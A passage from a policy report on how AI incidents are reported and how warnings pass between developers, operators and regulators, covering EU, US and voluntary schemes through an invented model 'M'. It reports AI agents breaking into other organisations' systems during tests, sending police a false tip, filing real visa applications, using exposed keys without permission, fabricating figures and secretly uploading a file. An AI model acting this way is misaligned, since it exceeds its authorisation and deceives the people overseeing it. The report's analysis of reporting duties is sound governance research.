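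Companies that read only the July message would have known to check their network settings, but not that users of Mythos 5 also had a reason to check the model. The UK institute's results also suggest a reason to check it, since Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. That count doesn't adjust for how often the institute ran each model, which could partly explain the difference. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. Delaying the first notice until the analysis was complete would still have been worse. A short early warning and a later correction would have served the other developers better than either alone.

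Google, by contrast, made sure that the three companies knew but did not tell the public, on the grounds that its models had done no damage. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, criticise it for staying silent for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. The silence probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, who had already heard from Irregular. But it hid how many customers the fault had affected, which made the series look shorter than it was.

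### Where the time went

Three dates matter in each of these cases: when the harm happened, when the developer found out and when it told the people affected.

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Developer found out | Those affected heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | Around 11 July | Unclear | About 21 July |
| First three Claude incidents (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
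| Gemini incidents (Google) | May | End of July | Date unclear |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

The last row comes from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A model that Anthropic was testing sent the police a false tip, and the police complained about the delay of roughly two months. Most of that delay, as in the three Claude incidents, came before Anthropic knew anything had happened. A deadline counted from discovery would have shortened the delay by days.

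Slow discovery also lets a company repeat its own mistake. Hoefer describes another model in Anthropic's tests that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a US State Department website and submitted it instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August, which suggests nobody had spotted the May ones in time to prevent the later ones.

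Sometimes a developer knows about an incident but delays the warning. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a website for Medicare statistics, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. These few events became public because a developer disclosed them or a journalist asked, so we can't tell from them which kind of delay is typical.

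### Why a series is harder to see when the model is the shared part

There seems to be no case as well documented as Irregular's in which separate operators of one model suffer the same harm in turn, as in the invented example. Such series may be rare, but they could also go unnoticed, because most of the circumstances that exposed Irregular's case would be missing.

Hacking a company is obviously harmful once somebody looks, but a wrong answer about two medicines looks like any other answer. Irregular's customers were a few large companies that had the staff to search millions of records, and journalists were following all of them. The companies also shared a supplier that could connect one customer's news to another's.

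A lawsuit can end without anyone gathering the evidence. The Marietta patient settled with AECL out of court, and Leveson and Turner found the details of her accident sketchy because nobody had investigated it carefully.

Most importantly, Anthropic keeps the transcripts of its tests, so in July it could go back to something that had happened in April. M's provider could rarely look back that far, because logs of ordinary customer traffic are usually not kept that long.

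## Who must warn whom under the law?

News of the open connection in Irregular's test environments spread between companies largely because they chose to share it. AI law mostly requires organisations to report to an authority, and rarely to other organisations that use the same model. No rule discussed here makes one operator warn another, but several laws make a seller warn its own customers.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

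The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its warning duties mainly cover "high-risk" systems, which are AI used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment or credit scoring (Annex III), and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (Annex I). The Act calls whoever supplies the finished high-risk system its "provider", so an integrator that builds M into a high-risk product and sells it under its own name is the provider, and M's developer is only a supplier.

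| Article | Who must tell whom | When | Must anyone tell the other operators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26(5) | An operator that finds a serious incident tells the system's provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | No |
| 73 | The system's provider tells the authority in the country where the incident happened | Within 15 days of learning of it, 10 for a death, 2 for the gravest cases | No |
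| 72 | The system's provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs, some of it from operators | For as long as the system is in use | No |
| 20 | A provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act corrects it and tells distributors and, "where applicable", operators | Immediately | Yes, if they use the same system |
| 25(4) | A supplier gives the system's provider the information that their written contract specifies | As the contract says | No |

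A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Operators have a second duty, which applies even if no one has been harmed. Under Article 26, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), an operator that has reason to think normal use of the system may pose a risk must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system. An operator that can't reach the provider after a serious incident takes over the duty to report under Article 73. Operators must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them. In the invented example, the complaint arrived after five weeks, so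 such a log would still exist.

The 15 days in Article 73 are a maximum. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before making any change to the system, even an urgent patch, that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

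Article 73 requires the provider to cooperate with the authorities, but it doesn't require the companies in the chain to cooperate with each other. If the integrator suspects that M caused the error, the article doesn't oblige M's developer to help find out. Article 20 requires a provider to investigate a risk together with the operator that reported it, but it doesn't mention suppliers.

The integrator has to rely on Article 25(4), which requires a supplier to give the system's provider the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act. That could include incidents in other customers' products, though the article does not list them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added breaches of this requirement to the offences that can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

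Other operators may still hear of the harm from the authorities, but only if an official decides that they should. An authority that receives a report under Article 73 must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of any serious incident. The EU's general market-surveillance law also lets an authority order a company to alert users who are at risk.

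### Which rules would cover the pharmacy chain?

In the invented example, the answer depends on what the integrator sold. A general customer-service assistant is probably not high-risk, in which case none of the five articles in the table applies to it. But according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines take into account how a company actually presents its system, so a clause forbidding medical use would not keep the assistant out of the high-risk category if the marketing suggested that use.

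If the integrator sells the assistant for checking medicines, the assistant could count as a medical device, and as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The hospital stay would fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead.

That law also requires a manufacturer that corrects a device for safety reasons to send the device's users a "field safety notice" without delay. Other pharmacies with the same assistant would receive the notice, but the insurer's health line and the clinic would not, because they run M inside other products. Article 20 has the same limit. Both rules apply to a product, but the flaw in the example is in the underlying model.

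The integrator may not have to tell M's developer either. Article 25(4) covers what a supplier owes the system's provider, but no matching article requires the provider to report a harm back to its supplier. Unless their contract requires a report, the integrator could lawfully say nothing to the developer about the hospital stay.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Articles 20, 25 and 26 belong to Chapter III of the Act. The Omnibus, published on 24 July 2026, postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III areas and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It did so mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

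Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Provisions it did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026, according to the law-firm alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On paper, then, providers of high-risk systems have had to report serious incidents since that date.

The duty seems to bind almost nobody yet. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date, including any on sale today, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If one copy was sold before the date, later copies of the same type are exempt too. Providers and operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

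Lawmakers apparently expected the reporting rules to start operating at the same time as the rest. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires, and calls for matching incident rules for machinery by August 2028. This is an interpretation, though, and a cautious provider might report anyway. It is also unclear whether replacing version 3 of M with version 4 would count as a significant change in the design of the product around it. If it does, products whose models change often could lose the exemption soon after the new dates.

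The official guidance on Article 73, which the Act required the Commission to issue by 2 August 2025, could have settled such points. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), companies could comment until 7 November, and the final version was meant to apply from 2 August 2026. It had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed progress after the Omnibus, and there has been no sign of it since.

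Some countries may not have an office ready to receive reports. At the time of that review, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and three more were awaiting final national decisions.

### What the model's own provider owes

Providers of general-purpose models such as M have separate duties, whatever products the models end up in. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus didn't delay them. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must report serious incidents and possible fixes "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

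Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines for reporting serious incidents without "undue delay". The first report is due within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

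Commitment 9 also asks providers to search for incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to tell integrators and users how to report harms. This is useful because the model's provider would otherwise probably hear little from them. But integrators and users don't have to report, and the provider doesn't have to pass on what it learns to its other customers.

The closest thing to such a duty is in Article 53. Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build systems on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, and keep it up to date. A known tendency to understate the danger of combining two medicines is arguably a limitation, so M's provider would have to add it. This is a weak warning, though, because the integrator has to reopen the document to notice the change. Providers also owe the documentation only to companies that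 build systems, not to operators that merely use them. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, so the operators of the eight downloaded copies of M may not be covered.

Under the Omnibus, if the same company or group develops both the model and a high-risk system built on it, serious-incident reports go to the AI Office instead of national authorities, so all reports about that system would be in one place. If M failed in several integrators' products, the reports would first go to authorities in different countries, and somebody at the Commission would have to notice that they concerned the same model.

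The Hugging Face intrusion was the first prominent test of these rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but warn that similar events in future may fall outside the Act. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, and any follow-up was then up to the regulator and the company. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the industry.

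### California, New York and Congress

In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. California followed in September 2025 with SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models, those trained with very large amounts of computing power, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

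The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow and covers four types of event. The theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model count only if somebody is hurt. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, which is defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The fourth type is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

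According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet this threshold. Arnold and Llerena had raised that possibility in July. The hospital stay in the invented example would be much further below the threshold.

California does not publish the individual reports. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary. An operator might learn from it that a certain type of incident had occurred, perhaps a year earlier, but probably not which model caused it.

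New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers a shorter deadline for reporting an incident, 72 hours after they determine that it has occurred, but the report again goes to the state.

Congress has not passed a general duty to report AI incidents, though the FRONTIER Act would create one. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July 2026 version of the bill, lists the bill's main elements as including incident reporting, independent audits, an emergency authority and a clause overriding state law on three functions. The sponsors have since revised the bill, and it had not become law by early December.

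### Laws that do require a warning to users

Legislators can require both reports and warnings, as they have in security law. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report serious security incidents and any vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. Manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

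The Act also requires the manufacturer to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the problem and anything they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national computer-security teams that receive the reports may tell the users themselves. The AI Act's incident rules don't include this backup.

The law covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, including phone apps and locally installed programs, according to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026). It generally would not cover a model that customers reach only as a standalone online service. Even in a covered product, a wrong answer about medicines would not trigger the duty, because it isn't a security problem. If an attacker were hijacking the pharmacy's app, though, the integrator would have a day to report it and would then have to warn users.

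American product-liability law can also oblige a seller to warn its customers after the sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of state law that courts often consult, asks whether a reasonable seller would have sent a warning. It gives four conditions, which would apply to M's provider in the invented example as follows:

1. **The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.** This would hold once the hospital stay and its likely cause reached the provider.
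2. **The seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume they don't know of the risk.** The provider can identify its 20 direct customers. It can't identify the eight operators with downloaded copies.
3. **A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.** An operator could send such questions to a pharmacist the same day.
4. **The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.** An email to 20 customers costs very little.

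This is the closest match to the duty the 40 operators would need, since the warning goes directly to people who can act on it. However, it has no deadline and no regulator, and a court considers whether a warning was owed only after someone has been harmed and sued. States differ on whether they recognise the duty, and courts have not settled when AI output counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead.

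The first condition also gives providers a reason not to collect complaints, because a provider that collects them is more likely to know of a risk and therefore to owe a warning. The words "should know" weaken that reason but probably don't remove it.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that exists because it failed to supply a safety update within its control. This gives the provider a strong reason to fix M but a weaker reason to tell operators what was wrong, since victims can claim compensation for a defect whether or not anyone sent a warning.

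### Harms that are too small one at a time

Most of these laws require an event to be reported only if it is serious enough. This works badly when a model harms many people slightly, or when each operator sees only one case of a larger pattern.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten incidents through a set of rules for deciding which ones need an international response. Its eight criteria draw on AI laws and on established practice in public health, finance and other fields. For each incident, the researchers asked whether the criteria would have triggered, at which step and on what evidence, then changed details to see when the answer changed. They classed five incidents as "escalate", two as "alert" (worth sharing information about) and three as "discard".

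The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-backed cyberattack. They worked less well for sexualised images of real people that users created with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image on its own might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, and only level 4 or 5 triggers escalation. The case escalated because, under one criterion, incidents with a common cause are judged together. Judging incidents together also caught a case about psychological harm, based on OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

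Gomez and colleagues conclude that California's law, which is built around "a single incident", would miss such harms because it has no rule for grouping incidents, and that the AI Act mentions risks spreading along the value chain without saying how to detect a pattern. They base this on reading the legal texts, having tested the incidents against their own criteria and not against each law. They acknowledge that other assessors might have made different judgements. Neither the image case nor the psychological one reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the scale's own definitions, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The decision to escalate must have depended partly on a judgement that the combined harm was worse than the scale could express.

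The AI Act has one rule that applies across cases, a two-day deadline for reporting a "widespread infringement", which includes the same unlawful practice by one company in at least three EU countries at once. That could cover a biased hiring tool, but it seems unlikely to cover a model that makes an occasional mistake about medicines. The draft guidance on Article 73 may make small harms harder to report, because it counts infringements of fundamental rights only when they are large in scale, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. An operator that sees one unfair refusal can't tell whether it is part of a large series.

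The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at banks and other financial firms, has a more practical rule. A firm must treat repeated incidents as one major incident if they share an apparent root cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the thresholds, which include affecting more than 10% of users or more than 100,000 clients. The rule does not require a firm to group its incidents with those of other firms.

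In the invented example, M's rare harm was assumed to occur 0.2 times a month at each operator, so an operator expects 1.2 cases in six months. It has about a 34% chance of seeing two or more, the minimum needed for grouping. If only one case in ten is reported, that chance falls below 1%. All 40 operators together would expect 48 cases in the same six months. A grouping rule would therefore help much more if it applied to whoever can see reports about M from several operators, such as the provider or the Commission.

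Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring harms that never stop much as banks monitor fraud. Banks expect some losses, set a tolerance and raise an alarm when losses exceed it. A developer would likewise report an abnormal change in the rate of harm, because a trigger that is always on gives no useful information. They say this first needs agreed categories of harm and continuous monitoring, and neither exists yet.

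The method can miss a flaw like M's. If version 3 has understated the danger at the same rate since its release, that rate is part of the baseline, and no abnormal change will appear. The tolerance would have to come from an outside comparison, such as how often pharmacists make the same mistake.

### Proposals to widen the duties, and the objections

GovAI recommends seven changes to the reporting laws for frontier developers:

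- Require reports of near misses as well as harms.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations when an incident or near miss is serious enough.
- Make it easier to establish whose AI agent did something.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out "safe harbours", legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
- Make developers plan and carry out fixes, and ensure that lessons reach the rest of the industry.

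Several of these proposals respond directly to the Hugging Face case. A near-miss rule might have covered OpenAI's alert of 27 June, and with better attribution Hugging Face would have learned sooner whose agents it was dealing with. The proposal on preserving data would address a wider problem, which is that most logs are kept only briefly.

The obvious objection to a duty to report near misses is the burden. EU lawmakers have just postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because compliance was proving more burdensome than they had expected. A near-miss duty could be much more burdensome still, depending on how a near miss is defined. Anthropic's search of its test records took far more work than a report would have. Anthropic has the resources for such a search but a small integrator doesn't, so it makes sense that the brief is aimed at frontier developers. For everyone else, a duty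 to report near misses that staff have already noticed would be much less work than a duty to look for them.

Too many reports could also bury the important ones. Gomez and colleagues found this to be a real danger with harms that are always present. However, only two of their ten incidents were classified as "alert", the category that mainly captures near misses and early signals. Ten chosen cases can't show how many reports a law would generate, but they suggest that a near-miss category need not include everything.

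Confidentiality is the harder objection. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests safe harbours to overcome developers' fear of legal exposure. But if a safe harbour makes a report unusable in court, the customer who went to hospital may lose the best evidence of what the company knew. A narrower protection could keep the report out of court but leave the company's underlying logs and test results available to the customer's lawyers. Companies would like that less, so they might file fewer candid reports.

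Even if legislators adopted all seven proposals, the operators of M might receive no warnings. GovAI mainly wants lessons to reach other developers, who can change how they train and test their models. An operator needs a short, practical warning. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires something similar for security problems, so a duty to send one would not be a new kind of law. However, it would have to cover every product that contains the model, which no existing rule does.

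## Which channels carry incident information between organisations?

No law requires anyone to warn all 40 operators of M, so they depend on channels that companies, non-profits and governments have set up for other reasons. Many such channels exist, but their founders mostly intended them for researchers, security teams or model developers, and seldom for companies that only bought a chat assistant.

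### Public databases and their alerts

Anyone can submit an incident to the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, and anyone can read what it publishes. According to Longpre and colleagues, the submission form has 19 fields, seven of them required, and reporters can stay anonymous. Editors review submissions before publishing them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor relies less on volunteers because software gathers news stories and groups those about the same event.

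Neither database has a deadline for adding incidents, and both depend mostly on journalists. A harm therefore appears when it becomes news or when somebody submits it. In the invented example, the hospital stay would be missing from both unless the customer, the hospital or the pharmacy chain made it public.

If an incident appears in the AI Incident Database, some operators could hear of it automatically, because readers can sign up for a free email whenever a new incident involves a particular company. This is the closest thing to a public warning service for organisations that use AI without building it.

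Whether an operator gets an email depends on which names the entry contains. The customer dealt with an assistant branded by the pharmacy chain, so the entry would name the chain. It would name the integrator only if somebody asked who had built the assistant, and M's provider only if somebody then asked what the assistant ran on. If the entry didn't name the provider, an operator that follows only the provider would get no email. An operator that doesn't know its own product contains M would not think to follow the provider. An operator can close part of the gap by also following its own integrator, which takes a minute.

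### What the reporting forms pass on

Somebody who finds a flaw can also report it to an organisation that might act on it. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed include four forms from AI developers, three from security bodies, and five from databases and similar projects. Nine of the 12 allow public disclosure and three allow anonymity. Most collect the model's name but not its version.

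Eight of the 12 coordinate with other organisations after they receive a report, but limits on what they accept make this less encouraging. The last column below shows whether each one's stated scope would cover the wrong answer about two medicines in the invented example.

| Systems that coordinate | What they accept | Would they take M's wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Security forms at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities in the company's own products | No |
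| CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities in any system | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | No |
| ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI | Probably not |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find AI flaws | Vulnerabilities and hazards, and incidents that somebody has already reported | Perhaps |
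| OECD | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities of all kinds | Yes |

The four systems that do not coordinate are OpenAI's form for objectionable content and three public databases: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and AVID. All three databases would accept a report of the wrong answer and publish it, but operators would have to find it themselves. The systems that forward reports therefore mostly handle security flaws, while those that accept ordinary errors mostly don't forward them.

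Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Anyone who finds a flaw that affects several models has to report it several times, on forms that range from 7 fields at one of OpenAI's channels to 53 at ATLAS. Many researchers did not know some of these channels existed.

### One report, many recipients

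FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, takes over the work of sending. A report passes through it like this:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case the tool refers the reporter to the authorities and accepts nothing, because merely possessing the evidence can be a crime.
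2. The reporter fills in a form whose questions depend on those answers. Six fields are compulsory and the longest version has about 30.
3. The tool turns the answers into a file in a standard format that other organisations' software can read.
4. It suggests recipients based on the model named in the report. They can include the developers concerned, security agencies, coordinators and incident databases, and the reporter decides which of them to keep.
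5. It sends the report to all of them, by email or straight into their systems.

A shared reporting channel could save a lot of effort. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

When the tool was released on 1 July 2026, the fifth step was a demo that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file to download, so the reporter still had to send the report.

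Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and in some sessions security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to clearer terms and an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer. These sessions show that people can complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and coordination to future work, along with flaws that spread through further training or programming interfaces, which are the kinds of flaws M's operators share.

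Even a finished FLARE-AI would not notify the other 39 operators. It would help a pharmacist in the invented example who knew that the assistant ran on M to reach M's provider without looking up an address, but the provider would then have to decide whether to warn its customers. The tool's design reflects its makers' consultation with developers, security coordinators, database staff, academics and policy groups from 32 organisations, none of which was a hospital, a bank or a shop.

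By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copies of the reports. This protects reporters and avoids creating a central store of unfixed flaws that an attacker could steal. But it means the tool can't detect when similar cases recur, so one of the recipients has to count them. That recipient also has to recognise duplicates, since reports of a single event may now come from several sources.

Several of the same researchers had contributed to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which went beyond a form and recommended a central organisation to sort incoming flaws and coordinate the parties they affect. No such organisation exists, though it would be a natural place for both the counting and the warnings.

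### Why the software industry's system doesn't carry AI flaws

Software security has had a way to pass warnings between organisations for decades. Somebody finds a vulnerability, and a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center privately tells the makers of the affected software. Once a fix is ready, the vulnerability is usually published with a CVE number, a public identifier that any company can check against a list of the software it runs. A company can learn that it is exposed even if it has never dealt with the person who found the vulnerability.

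The CVE system carries hardly any information about flaws in AI models. Longpre and colleagues mention only two CVE entries related to machine learning, and they give two reasons why the system suits models badly. The first is that a program is usually either vulnerable or not, while a model gives a bad answer some of the time. The second is that most people use models through an online service that may not show which version is running, so a flaw may no longer be reproducible by the time somebody checks.

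Jacob Krell, a security executive at Suzu Labs, makes a similar point about AI agents in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. He says that when a model uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue and no identifier to publish. He is right that the existing scheme has no place for such incidents, but a warning can be useful without a patch. The warning "Send such questions to a pharmacist" would protect customers for as long as the flaw lasts. The missing identifier matters more, because without one an operator cannot search for its own model and version and find every known flaw.

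### Exchanges between developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of large AI developers. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the gravest risks of advanced AI, and six have taken part so far: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

- **Weaknesses,** such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
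- **Threats,** such as signs that a particular group is trying to break into a model.
- **Capabilities of concern,** such as skill at cyberattacks or at developing biological weapons.

Information shared through the Forum goes to its members. The Forum's issue brief of 12 May 2026 lists nine purposes for which members may use it, including better safeguards, evaluations and incident response. Telling customers is not one of them. A member that learned of a flaw this way could fix its model, and its operators might never know that they had been exposed.

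The brief, like the NIST slides of the same title, separates information sharing from incident reporting. It explains that the difference matters to the Forum because sharing depends on trust, and companies will say less if taking part can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. Reporting duties should therefore cover only precisely defined events, and near misses mostly belong in voluntary channels.

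GovAI, by contrast, wants developers to be required to report near misses. The Forum's members would be bound by this duty, so their preference for voluntary channels is unsurprising, but the worry about candour still seems fair. A law could address it by requiring companies to report their own near misses but not what they hear from other members.

The Forum says its first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, though the brief gives no example. Incidents in 2026 give less support for that claim. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all belonged to the Forum when their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The members may have exchanged information privately, but the message known to have prompted a search of records was OpenAI's public disclosure.

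OpenAI has since made such messages more regular. In September 2026 it published six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025, and a procedure for future ones. Any employee can flag a case, and staff then sort it. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, cases ready for disclosure should appear within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Larger cases, particularly those involving third parties, can take longer.

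Operators could use some of these reports as warnings. In one case, a model was asked for a company's earnings. It searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another, a model uploaded a file to a public website so it could cite the file as a source, and didn't tell the user. A company that uses agents for research could search its logs for both behaviours.

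The procedure has two limits for operators like M's. First, it covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that nobody intended, such as hiding a mistake or evading a restriction, so a sincere error about two medicines would probably not qualify. Second, ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's caution that the reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs. Without an exposure count, readers who know what to look for still can't estimate how likely it is.

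### SAFE, an exchange that operators could join

The break-ins also led to a proposal for a much wider exchange, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 organisations that Nvidia launched in July, published a draft on 4 August 2026. Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), the proposed members include AI deployers and enterprise customers as well as model developers, researchers, and "evaluation, hosting, cloud, and tool providers". Governments could attend as observers but would have no control.

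Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report: an AI system that enters or exploits another organisation's system without permission, one that exposes confidential information, and one that keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Certain near misses would count too. Believing that the environment was a simulation would be no excuse for silence, a rule that seems aimed squarely at the July incidents. The draft sets these deadlines:

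| What a member would do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the affected organisations | As soon as possible, and within 72 hours for customers whose data has credibly been exposed |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where security and legal limits allow | 30 days |
| Report on the repairs | 90 days |

SAFE would look for failures that recur across reports and publish advice for preventing them. The advice could include reusable tests, detection rules and model configurations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Members would keep evidence such as prompts, logs, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. An operator at another company could use such a record to start replaying the incident, which most of today's incident forms don't allow.

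Most of the delay in 2026 came before anyone had noticed the open connection, and SAFE's reporting deadline would not have shortened that part because nobody had read the records. SAFE would have helped after the discovery. If Irregular and its customers had all been members, the first company to find the connection would have had to tell SAFE within four business days, and the exchange could then have asked every company that used outside test environments to check theirs.

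The near-miss rule is more promising. If OpenAI's alert of Saturday 27 June counted as a reportable near miss, the confidential report would have been due by Thursday 2 July, more than a week before the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the staff who let the test continue might well not have thought the alert worth reporting, and SAFE would have had no reason to warn Hugging Face in particular.

The draft could not have bound OpenAI in any case. Cybersecurity Dive pointed out in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, whose models had prompted the proposal, belonged to the alliance.

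SAFE has not started work, and no launch or final text has been made public. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, on 2 September. That month, the alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments. The alliance keeps growing, and GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced on 19 October that the software company had joined. The announcement covers shared tools and security practices and doesn't mention SAFE.

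Unlike most of these exchanges, the proposed SAFE would be one that the pharmacy chain in the invented example could join. The chain would then receive reports about agents that break into computers. The draft's list of reportable events doesn't cover the hospital stay, which involved no break-in and no leaked data.

### What the US government has planned and opened

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, power companies and other industries already have such centres, through which members warn each other about cyberattacks. The new one was meant to share news of threats to AI security among critical industries. The proposal's current status is unclear.

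Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes a newer channel called Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, the Department of War and CISA manage under a presidential order. AI developers and critical infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Gold Eagle receives software vulnerabilities that AI models have found, checks them, removes duplicates and passes the results to software makers, system operators and government agencies. It handles only flaws found in other software, so it doesn't cover flaws in an AI model's answers.

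Gold Eagle shows that a central body can handle checking and removing duplicates, which a pool of AI incidents would also need. It can also reach the affected companies through a disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute already ran.

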